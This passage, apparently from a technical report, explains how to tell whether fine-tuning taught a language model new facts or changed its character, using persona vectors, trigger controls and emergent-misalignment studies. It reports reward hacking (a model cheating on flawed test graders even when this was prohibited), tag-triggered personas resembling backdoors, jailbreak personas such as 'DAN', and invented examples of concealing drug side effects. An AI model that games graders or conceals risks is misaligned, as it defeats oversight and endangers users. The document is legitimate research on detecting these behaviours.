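Triggers can go unnoticed for a similar reason. Donoway and colleagues show that when a model learns a rule that lowers the loss by Δ on a share π of test questions, the average loss falls by only about π · Δ. If one question in a hundred contains the reference code and the loss on each of these falls by 3 nats, the average falls by 0.03 nats. The team should therefore calculate EDL separately for questions that contain the code.

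In principle, the team could also apply the measure to demonstrations of a trait. A small EDL would suggest that the model could already play a character with that trait, while a large one would show that the replies contained much that the model couldn't predict. But the theory covers supervised training on tasks and doesn't identify what kind of regularity a model has learned. A complicated new format could raise EDL as much as an unfamiliar character would.

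### Chess puzzles and unfamiliar codes

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning can teach a model new skills or only draws out existing ones. Marks and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. The one by Guo and others, on encryption schemes, suggests that models struggle to learn new skills, while the one by Donoway and others, on chess puzzles, suggests that they can. The team therefore can't assume that every new behaviour came from the base model.

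The chess result has some precedent. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) reported that pretrained models with 28 million and 125 million parameters learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems after fine-tuning on between 1,000 and a million examples. A skill that needs a very large number of examples looks more like one that fine-tuning taught than one it unlocked.

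It is less clear what these models learned. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) tested KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that can only do chess puzzles. KinGPT beat recent open chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, and the paper concludes that such scores can come from matching patterns without a deeper understanding of the game. A high puzzle score may therefore reflect a much narrower skill than playing chess. Training could still have taught the models something, since a model can learn patterns from scratch too.

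The chess and encryption results are compatible. Fine-tuning may teach some skills readily and others hardly at all, depending on the amount of data and how closely the task resembles earlier training. The team should therefore test each skill separately. The team could check whether the dose-conversion examples also changed the model's character by training another copy on the same calculations without any patients, advice or conversation. If this copy gives unrequested conversions as often as the tuned model does, learning the skill was enough to produce the behaviour.

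Skill and disposition may be harder to separate after extensive reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues note that networks with no pretraining have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without imitating human games. These networks' goal-directed play can't have come from a persona in human text. A language model that learned a long, difficult task through enough trial and error could in principle acquire a new way of pursuing goals along with the skill. A control that teaches the skill in the same way might then teach the disposition too.

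### Personas that appear only with a tag

A trigger can also control a whole persona. Berczi and colleagues also built prompts with equal numbers of biographical answers that pointed to Hitler and ordinary assistant answers, such as that an AI has no birthplace, and put tags around only the biographical ones. When the final question had the same tags, the model identified as Hitler in nearly all of its replies. Without them, it stayed closer to the usual assistant. The effect reversed when the researchers tagged the assistant answers instead, which showed that it depended on which answers the tags marked.

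This experiment changed no weights, so a model can learn from its prompt alone to switch characters at an arbitrary signal. The same switch in a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that training has created a character.

Berczi and colleagues also trained the link into the weights of GPT-4.1, using 90 tagged biographical answers mixed with the model's own ordinary output. They then added ordinary assistant answers to the prompt as counter-evidence.

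| Counter-evidence in the prompt | Identifies as Hitler before | Identifies as Hitler after |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger tags | 60% | 0% |
| Without the trigger tags | 60% | 72% |

They suggest that the model keeps separate estimates of who is speaking, one for tagged text and one for untagged text. On this account, untagged counter-evidence changes only the estimate for untagged text, which increases the contrast between the two. The fall to zero is strong evidence that tagged evidence affects the tagged persona. The rise to 72% is less certain. If each rate comes from 100 replies, as in their main experiments, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, so the 12-point rise is only 1.8 standard errors.

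Counter-evidence in the wrong format may have no effect on a triggered persona. If the drug-recall team tries to restore the usual assistant with ordinary dialogue and fails, the persona may look deeply entrenched when adding the reference code to the same dialogue would have removed it.

### How far a behaviour spreads from its training context

Some behaviours appear only with the prompt used in training, and others appear everywhere. Zhao and colleagues proposed the Persona Hierarchy Model to explain the difference. It ties a behaviour's spread to how close the training prompt is to the default persona, which is a reason for caution about treating widespread behaviours as part of the model's character and the rest as tricks.

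The researchers trained two starting models on each of four behaviours, using 15 different system prompts, to produce 120 models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering users and cheating on programming tests. How widely the goblin mentions spread varied greatly with the training prompt. Since the taught behaviour was the same, a stronger disposition to mention goblins can't explain the variation.

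Zhao and colleagues also directly changed how far a trained behaviour spread across prompts. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a system prompt describing a playful mentor as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it to cheat under the mentor prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the mentor prompt than under others, a difference that disappeared when the step was included. The web text contained no demonstrations of cheating, so the first step had made the mentor persona more like the default without teaching the model to cheat.

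They could also prevent a behaviour from spreading. Their method, persona-preserving regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's answers change in the absence of a system prompt:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E_x[KL(f_0(·|s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(·|s_ref, x))]

L_task is the ordinary training loss, f_0 is the model before training, f_θ is the model during training, and s_ref is the default context. E_x is the average over questions x, and KL measures the difference between the two models' answers, as before. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

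| Behaviour and method | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins, ordinary training | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins, with the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Cheating, ordinary training | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Cheating, with the penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |

The penalty reduced spread with little or no loss of learning, since both behaviours became slightly more common under the training prompt. It also made deliberately trained triggers more precise. Across four types of trigger, the model misbehaved less often when the trigger was absent and about as often when it was present.

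How broadly a behaviour spreads therefore depends partly on the training method, so breadth alone can't show that the behaviour belongs to a model's character. Zhao and colleagues studied fixed system prompts, and don't know whether the pattern holds when the context builds up over a conversation. They also present a prompt's distance from the default persona as a way to rank contexts, not to predict exactly how far a behaviour will spread.

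### The same trigger with a neutral behaviour

The best control for a triggered disposition is to train the same trigger on a behaviour that has nothing to do with character. Suppose a model is trained to conceal a drug's side effects when given the reference code, but sometimes conceals them without it. The team could train a second copy to write doses in words instead of figures when given the code. Both runs should use the same questions, training settings, and number of examples with and without the code.

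The following rates are invented.

| Behaviour taught with the code | Untuned model | After training, with the code | After training, without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals side effects | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Writes doses in words | 1% | 82% | 28% |

Without the code, concealment has risen by 25 points and spelled-out doses by 27. These similar rises suggest that the trigger doesn't confine any behaviour very well, rather than that the model has become secretive. If spelled-out doses had risen by only 3 points, the extra 22 points of concealment would need another explanation, possibly a change of disposition.

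A single neutral behaviour may be a poor guide. In Zhao and colleagues' results, cheating spread more completely than the goblin behaviour under the same training prompt, but the two behaviours also involved different kinds of question. The team should use several neutral behaviours that are about as easy to learn as concealment and have as many opportunities to appear, and train each with several seeds.

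The team should also look for traits that it didn't train. If the code makes the first model conceal side effects, flatter patients and lie about prices, and the neutral models do none of this, the code probably triggers a broader character. The team would then give the untuned model a prompt containing the facts, the rule about the code and a description of a dishonest salesman. If that prompt produces the same combination of traits, the model could already produce the character before training, and training gave it a new cue.

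## Test questions that the new facts do not answer

When the drug-recall team asks its fine-tuned model about the recalled drug, each reply reflects both what the model has learned and how it tends to treat patients. Careful control runs don't remove this problem, because a model that has learned about the recall will have more information about the drug to include in its replies. The team also needs questions whose answers don't depend on the new facts, and a scoring method that gives no credit for mentioning them.

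### How a new fact swamps a measure of overall change

One way to measure how much a model has changed is to calculate the KL divergence between its replies before and after training. Suppose the team codes two things in each reply: the disposition D, which is whether the reply warns the user, and the content C, which is whether it names the new fact. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into two parts:

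KL(total) = KL(disposition) + expected KL(content given disposition)

If p1 is the tuned model and p0 the untuned one, this is

KL(p1(D,C) ‖ p0(D,C)) = KL(p1(D) ‖ p0(D)) + Σ_d p1(d) · KL(p1(C|d) ‖ p0(C|d))

In an invented example, training raises the probability of naming the fact from 0.000001 to 0.9 and lowers the rate of warnings from 70% to 20%. For simplicity, both models are equally likely to name the fact whether or not they give a warning. The two parts, in bits, are then

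content: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.000001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.999999) ≈ 17.5

disposition: 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.77

The change in character accounts for about 4% of the 18.2-bit total. If the model had kept warning 70% of users, the total would still have been 17.5 bits, so the team can't tell from overall divergence whether most of the warnings have disappeared. The total also depends on how obscure the fact was. A fact a thousand times rarer would add 9 bits, and the share due to character would fall below 3% even if the model treated users the same way in both cases.

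The split depends on which variable the team codes first, unless warnings and the new fact are unrelated in both models, as they are in this example. Suppose instead that the untuned model's rare replies that name the batch read like stock lists, and only 20% of them include a warning. Coding the warning first still gives 0.77 bits for disposition, but coding the fact first gives only 0.08, because the two models now warn equally often in replies that name the batch. The total is about 17.5 bits either way.

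Coding the fact first is closer to the informed comparator because it compares how the two models behave once the fact is present. However, the team would need about three million replies from the untuned model for a 95% chance of seeing the fact once. In practice, it would have to put the fact in the prompt, which makes the comparison slightly different. Coding the warning first needs only ordinary samples. The team should choose the order before it sees the results.

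When a question gives neither model a reason to mention the recall, the content term is close to zero in either order, and nearly all of the coded divergence comes from disposition.

### Decisions with every relevant fact in the prompt

One kind of fact-neutral question presents a decision and includes all the relevant facts in the prompt. For example, a prompt might describe a customer who is buying hay-fever tablets and asks only about the price. It also states that the tablets make one person in ten drowsy, that the packet mentions this in small print, and that the customer is about to drive home. Both models have the same information about the risk, so a difference in how often they mention it is hard to attribute to the recall documents.

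The team can check whether a question is neutral by asking the untuned model with and without the new facts in its prompt. With 500 replies to each version, the standard error of the difference is at most 3.2 percentage points. If the rate of warnings clearly changes, the facts bear on the question, perhaps because they lead the model to treat every tablet as possibly contaminated. The team should screen the questions before looking at the tuned model's answers, because otherwise it could keep the ones that favour its theory.

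Language models fill in details that a prompt leaves out, so omitting them doesn't make the prompt neutral. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments in which language models play the human participants. In one example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start to play him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or as someone less active if the coach speaks generally. A difference in the man's satisfaction could then come from the coach or from the change in who the model is simulating.

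Their check uses negative controls, which are questions whose answers the experiment should not affect, such as the participant's race. They measure the difference between conditions by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_z |p1(z) − p0(z)|

The drug-recall team could apply this to its two models by asking each how old the customer probably is. Suppose the tuned model answers young, middle-aged and elderly in 20%, 30% and 50% of replies, and the untuned model gives those answers in 40%, 40% and 20%. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.3. Random variation makes the distance positive even between two batches of replies from the same model, so the team should measure that distance too and compare it with the 0.3.

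If the tuned model imagines older customers, it may give more warnings without being more inclined to warn a given customer. Lin and colleagues reduce such differences by adding the missing detail to the prompt, drawing its value equally from both conditions. Details relevant to the experiment's treatment and outcome helped substantially, while less relevant ones had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the bias worse. Adding a detail to the prompt can also make it too salient, as with the informed comparator. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) gives the example of competing prices. Mentioning the drive home may likewise prompt both models to warn almost everyone, so the test could not show a difference between them.

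But a tendency to assume that customers are frail could itself be part of a new character. The team can report how often each model gives warnings with and without the customer's age in the prompt. If the difference between the models disappears when the prompt includes the age, the change is in what the tuned model assumes about people.

Another option is to match the content of the test items. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote false statements that a historical figure would have believed and others, on the same topics, that the figure would have rejected. A model that had merely become bad at physics should accept both kinds, while a model in character should accept only the first. They used this contrast to study the network's internal activity, but it also works with ordinary questions. The team could ask each model to choose between two replies that contain the same facts, only one of which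 presents them as a warning.

### A coin toss

The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues goes further, because no fact about the world could reveal how a fair coin will land. Heads led to the dice problem and tails to the poisoning script. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, while its base model usually stayed near even odds.

A single example could reflect a habit of writing "heads". Marks and colleagues therefore paired each of five tasks that the model likes with each of five that it dislikes, and ran each pair twice, once with the liked task on heads and once with it on tails, for 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 versions. Suppose a habit adds b to the log-odds of heads, and a preference adds d to the log-odds of whichever side leads to the liked task. The log-odds of the liked task are then d + b when it is on heads and d − b when it is on tails, which average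 to d. The assistant model still favoured the liked task across the 50 versions, so a habit of writing "heads" can't explain the result.

The experiment does not show whose preference this is. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations. The network itself may have taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's, it may have learned to predict situations in which events generally go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to text by other speakers, including the user.

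The second explanation is partly about information. A model might learn during post-training that conversations in this format seldom turn to poisoning a city, and use that to predict the toss. It would have learned something about conversations without any change in its preferences. Repeating the experiment with pairs of harmless tasks that the model likes to different degrees would help, because neither result would lead to an unusual conversation. The comparison also can't show which part of post-training produced the effect, because the base and assistant models differ in everything that post-training changed.

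### Subjects that the training data left out

The drug-recall team can also ask about subjects that its documents don't cover, such as ladders or car repairs. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used this design to test an evil character, a sycophantic one and one that confidently makes things up. After training on one domain, models showed the trained traits in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophancy and fabrication scored much higher than evil, so a team that tested only one trait could misjudge how far character spreads.

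A low rate outside the training domain is hard to interpret without knowing what to expect. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* provides a benchmark. The researchers trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers to questions on one subject, then measured how often the same trait appeared in answers on that subject and on others. The questions themselves did not call for the trait. The two rates approximately satisfied

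Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate inside the training domain, p_out is the rate outside it, and α and β are constants for each pair of domains. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

When the researchers updated all layers of the network, a single line fitted the results from all five models well in each of 14 pairs of domains (R² of at least 0.9). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. The line is a less reliable guide to models that were not used to fit it. When the researchers predicted each model's results from the other four, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Between extreme sports and medicine, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes from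 0.39 to 0.66.

The team could use such a line to separate the effect of facts from that of a trait. It would fit the line to several models trained only on demonstrations, which its four-run design already includes. Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives warnings in 84% of its replies about blood-pressure drugs should then give them in about 54% of its replies about ladders:

−0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, and Φ(0.1) ≈ 0.54

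If the model trained on both facts and demonstrations warns 84% of patients but gives warnings in only 31% of its replies about ladders, it falls well below the line. On the line, a rate of 31% outside the domain corresponds to 50% inside it. The other 34 points are probably specific to the drug, which is what we would expect if the recall gave the model more to warn about. This estimate would be more reliable if the line were fitted to models of the same family, trained in the same layers.

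### Hiding the new names from the judge

Most of these studies use a second language model to score replies, and it may reward factual detail when it should be scoring character. For example, a model that names the batch, the month and the contaminant may seem more conscientious and caring than one that gives a vaguer reply, even if both would warn the same people.

The team can reduce this effect by replacing the new names with placeholders before scoring, so that "Check for batch 4471" becomes "Check for Item A". It should also replace older product names, dates and numbers in both models' replies, because otherwise the scorer could tell from the placeholders which model wrote a reply. Indirect references such as "the contamination last spring" should be replaced too.

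Peng and Chen (*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, 2026) set a precedent for masking, although they hid names from the model playing a character and not from the judge. They replaced the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder, then restored it in the replies before scoring. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's average score for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 on a scale of 1 to 5, a statistically significant drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell only from 3.25 to 3.23, and Llama 3.1 405B's stayed at 2.91. On a second benchmark, a judge preferred the replies written with the name more often than those written without it. A name can therefore carry information that the description leaves out, but the effect of hiding it varies with the model and can be small.

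The team could check its masking by collecting pairs of replies, one from each model, that show the trait equally strongly, and asking the judge which reply came from the tuned model. With 200 pairs, random guesses should be right between about 43% and 57% of the time. A higher score means that something other than the trait still identifies the tuned model, perhaps the length or formatting of its replies.

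Masking also removes information that judges sometimes need. A judge who reads "Do not take Item A with Item B" can tell that the reply contains a warning, but not whether the warning is correct. Masked scoring can therefore show whether a model warns people, but the team needs a second score, from a judge who has the names and an answer key, to find out whether it warns the right people.

### A disposition that vanished under better scoring

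A judge can also reward the style of a disposition when the disposition is missing. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. He first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples of this behaviour written by larger models. The results looked excellent at first, but he tested them again before releasing the paper.

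| Measure | First result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of its own uncertainty, scored by a language model | Up 33.9 points | From 12.39 to 12.07 out of 25 |
| Programming problems solved | Up 15.3 points | From 36% to 28% |

The awareness test had used different judge prompts for the two models, and the judge counted the hedging phrases from the training data as good judgement, whether or not the model used them in the right places. With the same judge prompts and generation settings for both models, the gain became a slight loss. The programming test had cut off replies at 512 tokens, which distorted the comparison, and doubling the limit turned that gain into a loss too.

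In another test, the models gave a wrong answer and then received a correction. The tuned model had learned self-correction phrases like "let me reconsider", but it recovered in 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the untuned model.

Another result shows why a test that counts confident or cautious phrases also needs to check whether each answer is correct. Before any training, Gemma 4 E2B answered 100 questions about French cooking. It sounded confident in 53 of its 58 correct answers and in 38 of its 42 wrong ones, or about 91% of the time in both cases. A model trained to hedge more often could sound humbler without giving readers a better idea of which answers to trust.

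Sadasivan's models had at most about 2.3 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show that fine-tuning fails to change dispositions in larger ones. Its lesson for the drug-recall team is that both models need the same judge prompt, the same settings and enough room to finish their answers, and that the test should include cases where the trained phrases would be inappropriate. For instance, a model that has learned when to warn people should not give a warning when a customer asks for the shop's opening hours.

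### Asking the tuned model to play other characters

The team can also ask the tuned model to answer as a character instead of as itself, such as a terse emergency dispatcher, an elderly nurse or a cheerful sales representative, and check whether the new fact, the trained trait or both persist. In the persona mixture, naming a character gives that persona most of the weight, so a change in the persona weights can explain little of what persists. Changes in how the character itself answers must come from p(y|z, x). The result is also evidence about whether the same persona weights can describe the model across prompts.

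| New fact in other characters | Trained trait in other characters | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Disappears | All personas share the information, but the trait belongs to the default character |
| Persists | Persists | Training changed many personas, or the role instruction is too weak |
| Disappears | Persists | The trait is broad, and the fact is hard to retrieve in other voices or the character shouldn't know it |
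| Disappears | Disappears | Both depend on the default character or the training context |

Suppose that after training, the default assistant gives warnings in 20% of replies, down from 70%, as in the earlier example. The nurse still gives them in 80% of replies and the sales representative in 40%, and all three name the recalled batch when asked. The first row then applies, and the simplest explanation is that the default assistant has become more like an existing character who gives fewer warnings. If the nurse's rate had also fallen to 20%, training would have changed how the model plays nurses.

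Sturgeon and colleagues note that a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA, which the model plainly has. A model playing a Victorian doctor would likewise be right to deny knowledge of the recall, so its denial would not show that it had failed to retain the fact. The team should use characters who could know about the recall, and add one who couldn't, to check that the model respects the limits of a role.

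The test also needs the untuned model's results in the same roles, because models rarely follow role instructions completely. When Zhao and colleagues gave the untuned Qwen3-4B a malicious system prompt that told it to accept harmful requests, it accepted 76% of them. The remaining refusals came from its usual character. A trait that persists in 20% of a new character's replies may therefore show only that the model did not fully adopt the role.

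Some trained traits persist far more strongly. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks to solutions that supplied their own empty test. The model never cheated this way before training. Afterwards it did so in 49.8% of its solutions under the programmer prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. The model had learned something about the grader, but no fact about the world explains why it would cheat when told not to. A team could separate knowledge of the flaw from the disposition to exploit it by describing the flaw to the untuned model and then prohibiting its use.

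*Story Imprinting* found that habits learned from story characters transferred to similar personas, including roles that base models picked up from a few examples. The assistant showed the habit even when the trigger came in the first message, though less often than in longer conversations. A test that asks each character only one question may therefore underestimate a trait.

### Character in agent tasks

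Changing the format can weaken a trait as much as changing the character does. *Open Character Training* (2025) tested how firmly its models held 11 trained personas. The original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to the request "Tell me more". Models trained in both stages kept to their persona more consistently than models trained in only the first.

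A classifier read each reply and predicted which persona wrote it. On ordinary chat replies from three small models, its macro-F1 score, which averages accuracy over the personas and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.86 and 0.95. In a later test, the same trained models were given a list of software tools and a task that ended with sending an email. On the text of those emails, the classifier's score across ten of the personas fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

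The personas were still present. Chance would give about 0.09, models with no character training scored close to that, and models with only the first stage of training scored 0.18 to 0.26. Most of the gap closed in a follow-up without the tools, so the agent setting seems to have mattered more than the email format. But the classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may be worse at recognising a persona in an email. A sarcastic assistant may also have good reason to leave sarcasm out of a message it sends for someone else.

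The drug-recall team would face the same problem if its model warned patients in chat but omitted the warning when filling in a prescription form. Before concluding that the trait is shallow, the team should have people label some of the forms and compare the judge's labels with theirs. It should also run the untuned model on the same forms with an instruction to warn patients. If that model omits the warning too, the form probably suppresses warnings whatever the model's character.

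## What changes inside the network

When a model's replies don't make clear why it changed, as with the missing warnings on the prescription form, the drug-recall team can look at the network's internal activity, which may help them tell a new fact from a change of character.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token is represented by a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers, and projecting an activation onto the direction measures how much of the pattern it contains. Steering moves activations along such a direction.

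A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and they interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

### A procedure for separating a trait from a fact

The team can combine methods from several studies into four steps.

1. Find the direction for volunteering warnings in the untuned model. The team asks about 20 questions, once with instructions to volunteer warnings and once with instructions not to, and averages the activations over the replies in each group. The direction v is the difference between the two averages.
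2. Have the tuned and untuned models read the same unrelated text, such as web pages about gardening, and measure how far training has moved the activations along v.
3. Repeat the measurement on the model trained only on the new facts.
4. Replace the tuned model's component along v with the untuned model's. Then check whether the warnings stop and whether the model can still answer questions about the recall.

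A direction like v is called a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines a persona vector as a difference in means. *Persona Matters* (2026) used five wordings of each instruction and kept only replies that a judge scored at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence.

The second and fourth steps use these formulas:

shift = average of (h_tuned − h_untuned) · v / ‖v‖²

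h′ = h_tuned − [(h_tuned − h_untuned) · v / ‖v‖²] v

Here h is an activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and h′ is the activation after the replacement. A shift of 1 equals the whole gap between replies with warnings and replies without them. The numbers below are invented, except for the warning rates before removal, which come from the earlier four-run example.

| Run | Shift along v | Warnings before removal | Warnings after removal | Names the batch after removal |
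|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 5% | 5% | Not taught |
| New facts only | 0.08 | 9% | 7% | 95% |
| Demonstrations only | 0.20 | 30% | 9% | Not taught |
| Both | 0.29 | 52% | 13% | 94% |

The new facts alone produce a shift of 0.08, so the team can't attribute the whole 0.29 shift to the demonstrations. Removing the direction cuts the last model's warnings from 52% to 13% but barely affects its knowledge of the batch. Most of the extra warnings therefore depend on this direction, which the untuned model already had.

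The team should repeat the removal with an arbitrary direction, such as the difference between the model's activations at two random tokens. If that also stops the warnings, the procedure may have damaged the model generally. If removing v has no effect, the trait may depend on other layers, so one failure doesn't rule out an existing trait.

### Features that control misaligned behaviour

The best-known evidence of this kind concerns emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper that appeared at ICLR 2026, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in eight domains, including health and car maintenance, and on secure or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pretraining text.

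They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after training on incorrect data, measured on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90% of replies coherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm.

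The models trained on correct advice control well for subject and format, but not for information, because incorrect advice also teaches false claims. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned too. This training supplied only a score for the model's own answers, so false claims in a training text can't explain the result. In their written reasoning, some of the models trained this way referred to themselves as characters such as "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a persona from a well-known prompt for evading safety training.

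In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models. They compared each misaligned model directly with one trained on good advice in the same domain, so that the effects of the domain would cancel out. The misaligned models had misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with at most 0.42% for the models trained on good advice. Of the 200 features that rose the most, the majority concerned things such as prompt structure, but the rest included features for jailbreak personas (characters that users invoke to get around safety training), manipulation and sarcasm.

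The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how strongly the feature affected behaviour. About 20% of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected by meaning could induce misalignment, and one raised the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 27B to 62%. They also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same 200. The average best rate was at most 0.2% for the random features, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected ones. The drug-recall team therefore can't skip the removal step, even if it finds a large shift.

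Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. In these experiments, the dialogue format or the model's phrasing mattered as well as the subject matter, which is another reason to match format and phrasing across the runs.

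Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but fine-tuning may have produced it in a more complicated way. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compares steering to a "blunt instrument" and notes that fine-tuning can cause subtler changes. Wang and colleagues found that different features produced different kinds of misaligned behaviour, and that no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. Training can also weaken features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened most relative to the control models represented an assistant persona, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1%.

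### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that Chen's team found that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all move a model along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as support for the view that fine-tuning selects among existing personas.

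Persona vectors can also help separate character from content. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* compared shifts along the evil vector after training on an evil character's replies and after training on incorrect advice. The evil character produced much larger shifts and stronger evil traits, so wrong information alone doesn't account for the difference. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found such vectors after only 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and found that different ways of eliciting a persona emphasised different sides of it. The drug-recall team should therefore extract its warning direction with more than one kind of instruction.

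In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and generated 1,200 replies for each. They averaged the activations for each role and found that the roles differed most along a direction running from fantastical characters to roles that resemble an AI assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation when it answers normally minus the average over the roles it fully played.

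A similar axis exists before post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the chat version's replies, the main directions in the two models were nearly identical, which shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them. Lu and colleagues also tested what base models write by steering two of them along the axis and having them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described helpful occupations, such as therapist, more often and religious purposes less often. The axis seems to begin as a direction for helpful people and become associated with AI later.

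Different characters can have similar positions on the axis. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved a model about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The position also depends strongly on the user's latest message, and emotional disclosures tend to move the model away from the Assistant. The drug-recall team's models should therefore read identical text in the second step. If each model read its own conversations, a shift caused by distressed patients in one set could be mistaken for a change of character.

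Lu and colleagues also tried something close to the removal step. Whenever an activation fell below a normal level on the axis, they raised it to that level. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests, including one of general knowledge. They had to intervene at several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect. The result suggests that researchers can change a persona component while leaving knowledge largely intact, although the experiment did not involve newly taught facts.

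### Traces of the training topic

A shift in activations on unrelated text may reflect the subject of the training documents. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its untuned version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

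When a tool translated vectors into words, 20% to 80% of the top words concerned the training topic. When the researchers steered the model with the difference, it wrote text like its training documents even in reply to unrelated requests. They also gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what the training was about. Using five exchanges with the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject or aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

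A topic can easily look like a trait in the drug-recall team's measurements. Suppose the recall documents shift the activations by a vector of length 10, that this vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the warning direction, and that v has length 12.5. The measured shift is then

10 × 0.1 / 12.5 = 0.08

which is the figure for the facts-only model in the table. The model could produce it without any greater tendency to warn people, just because text about a contaminated drug resembles text that contains warnings.

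*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) suggests that such overlaps can also affect behaviour. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so some features point in similar directions. In the paper's experiments, features of misalignment-causing data were closer to harmful features than features of other data were. On this account, strengthening a topic's features can also strengthen a neighbouring trait, so the facts-only run is needed to show how much of the trait came with the topic.

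Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Because the training documents all share a subject, a model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the component along the trace with the untuned model's, the same operation as in the drug-recall team's fourth step. Prediction became worse on the training documents and better on ordinary web text in two of three models. In the third, a small Gemma model, replacing other directions was also disruptive, so the result was unclear.

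Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the traces, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In the smallest Llama model, however, mixing also weakened learning of the false facts. The drug-recall team should therefore add the same web pages to all its runs and check that the models still learn the recall. It can also measure shifts at later tokens, where the traces were generally weaker. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the problem mainly affects narrow experiments like the team's.

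### When a fact and a tendency are both one added vector

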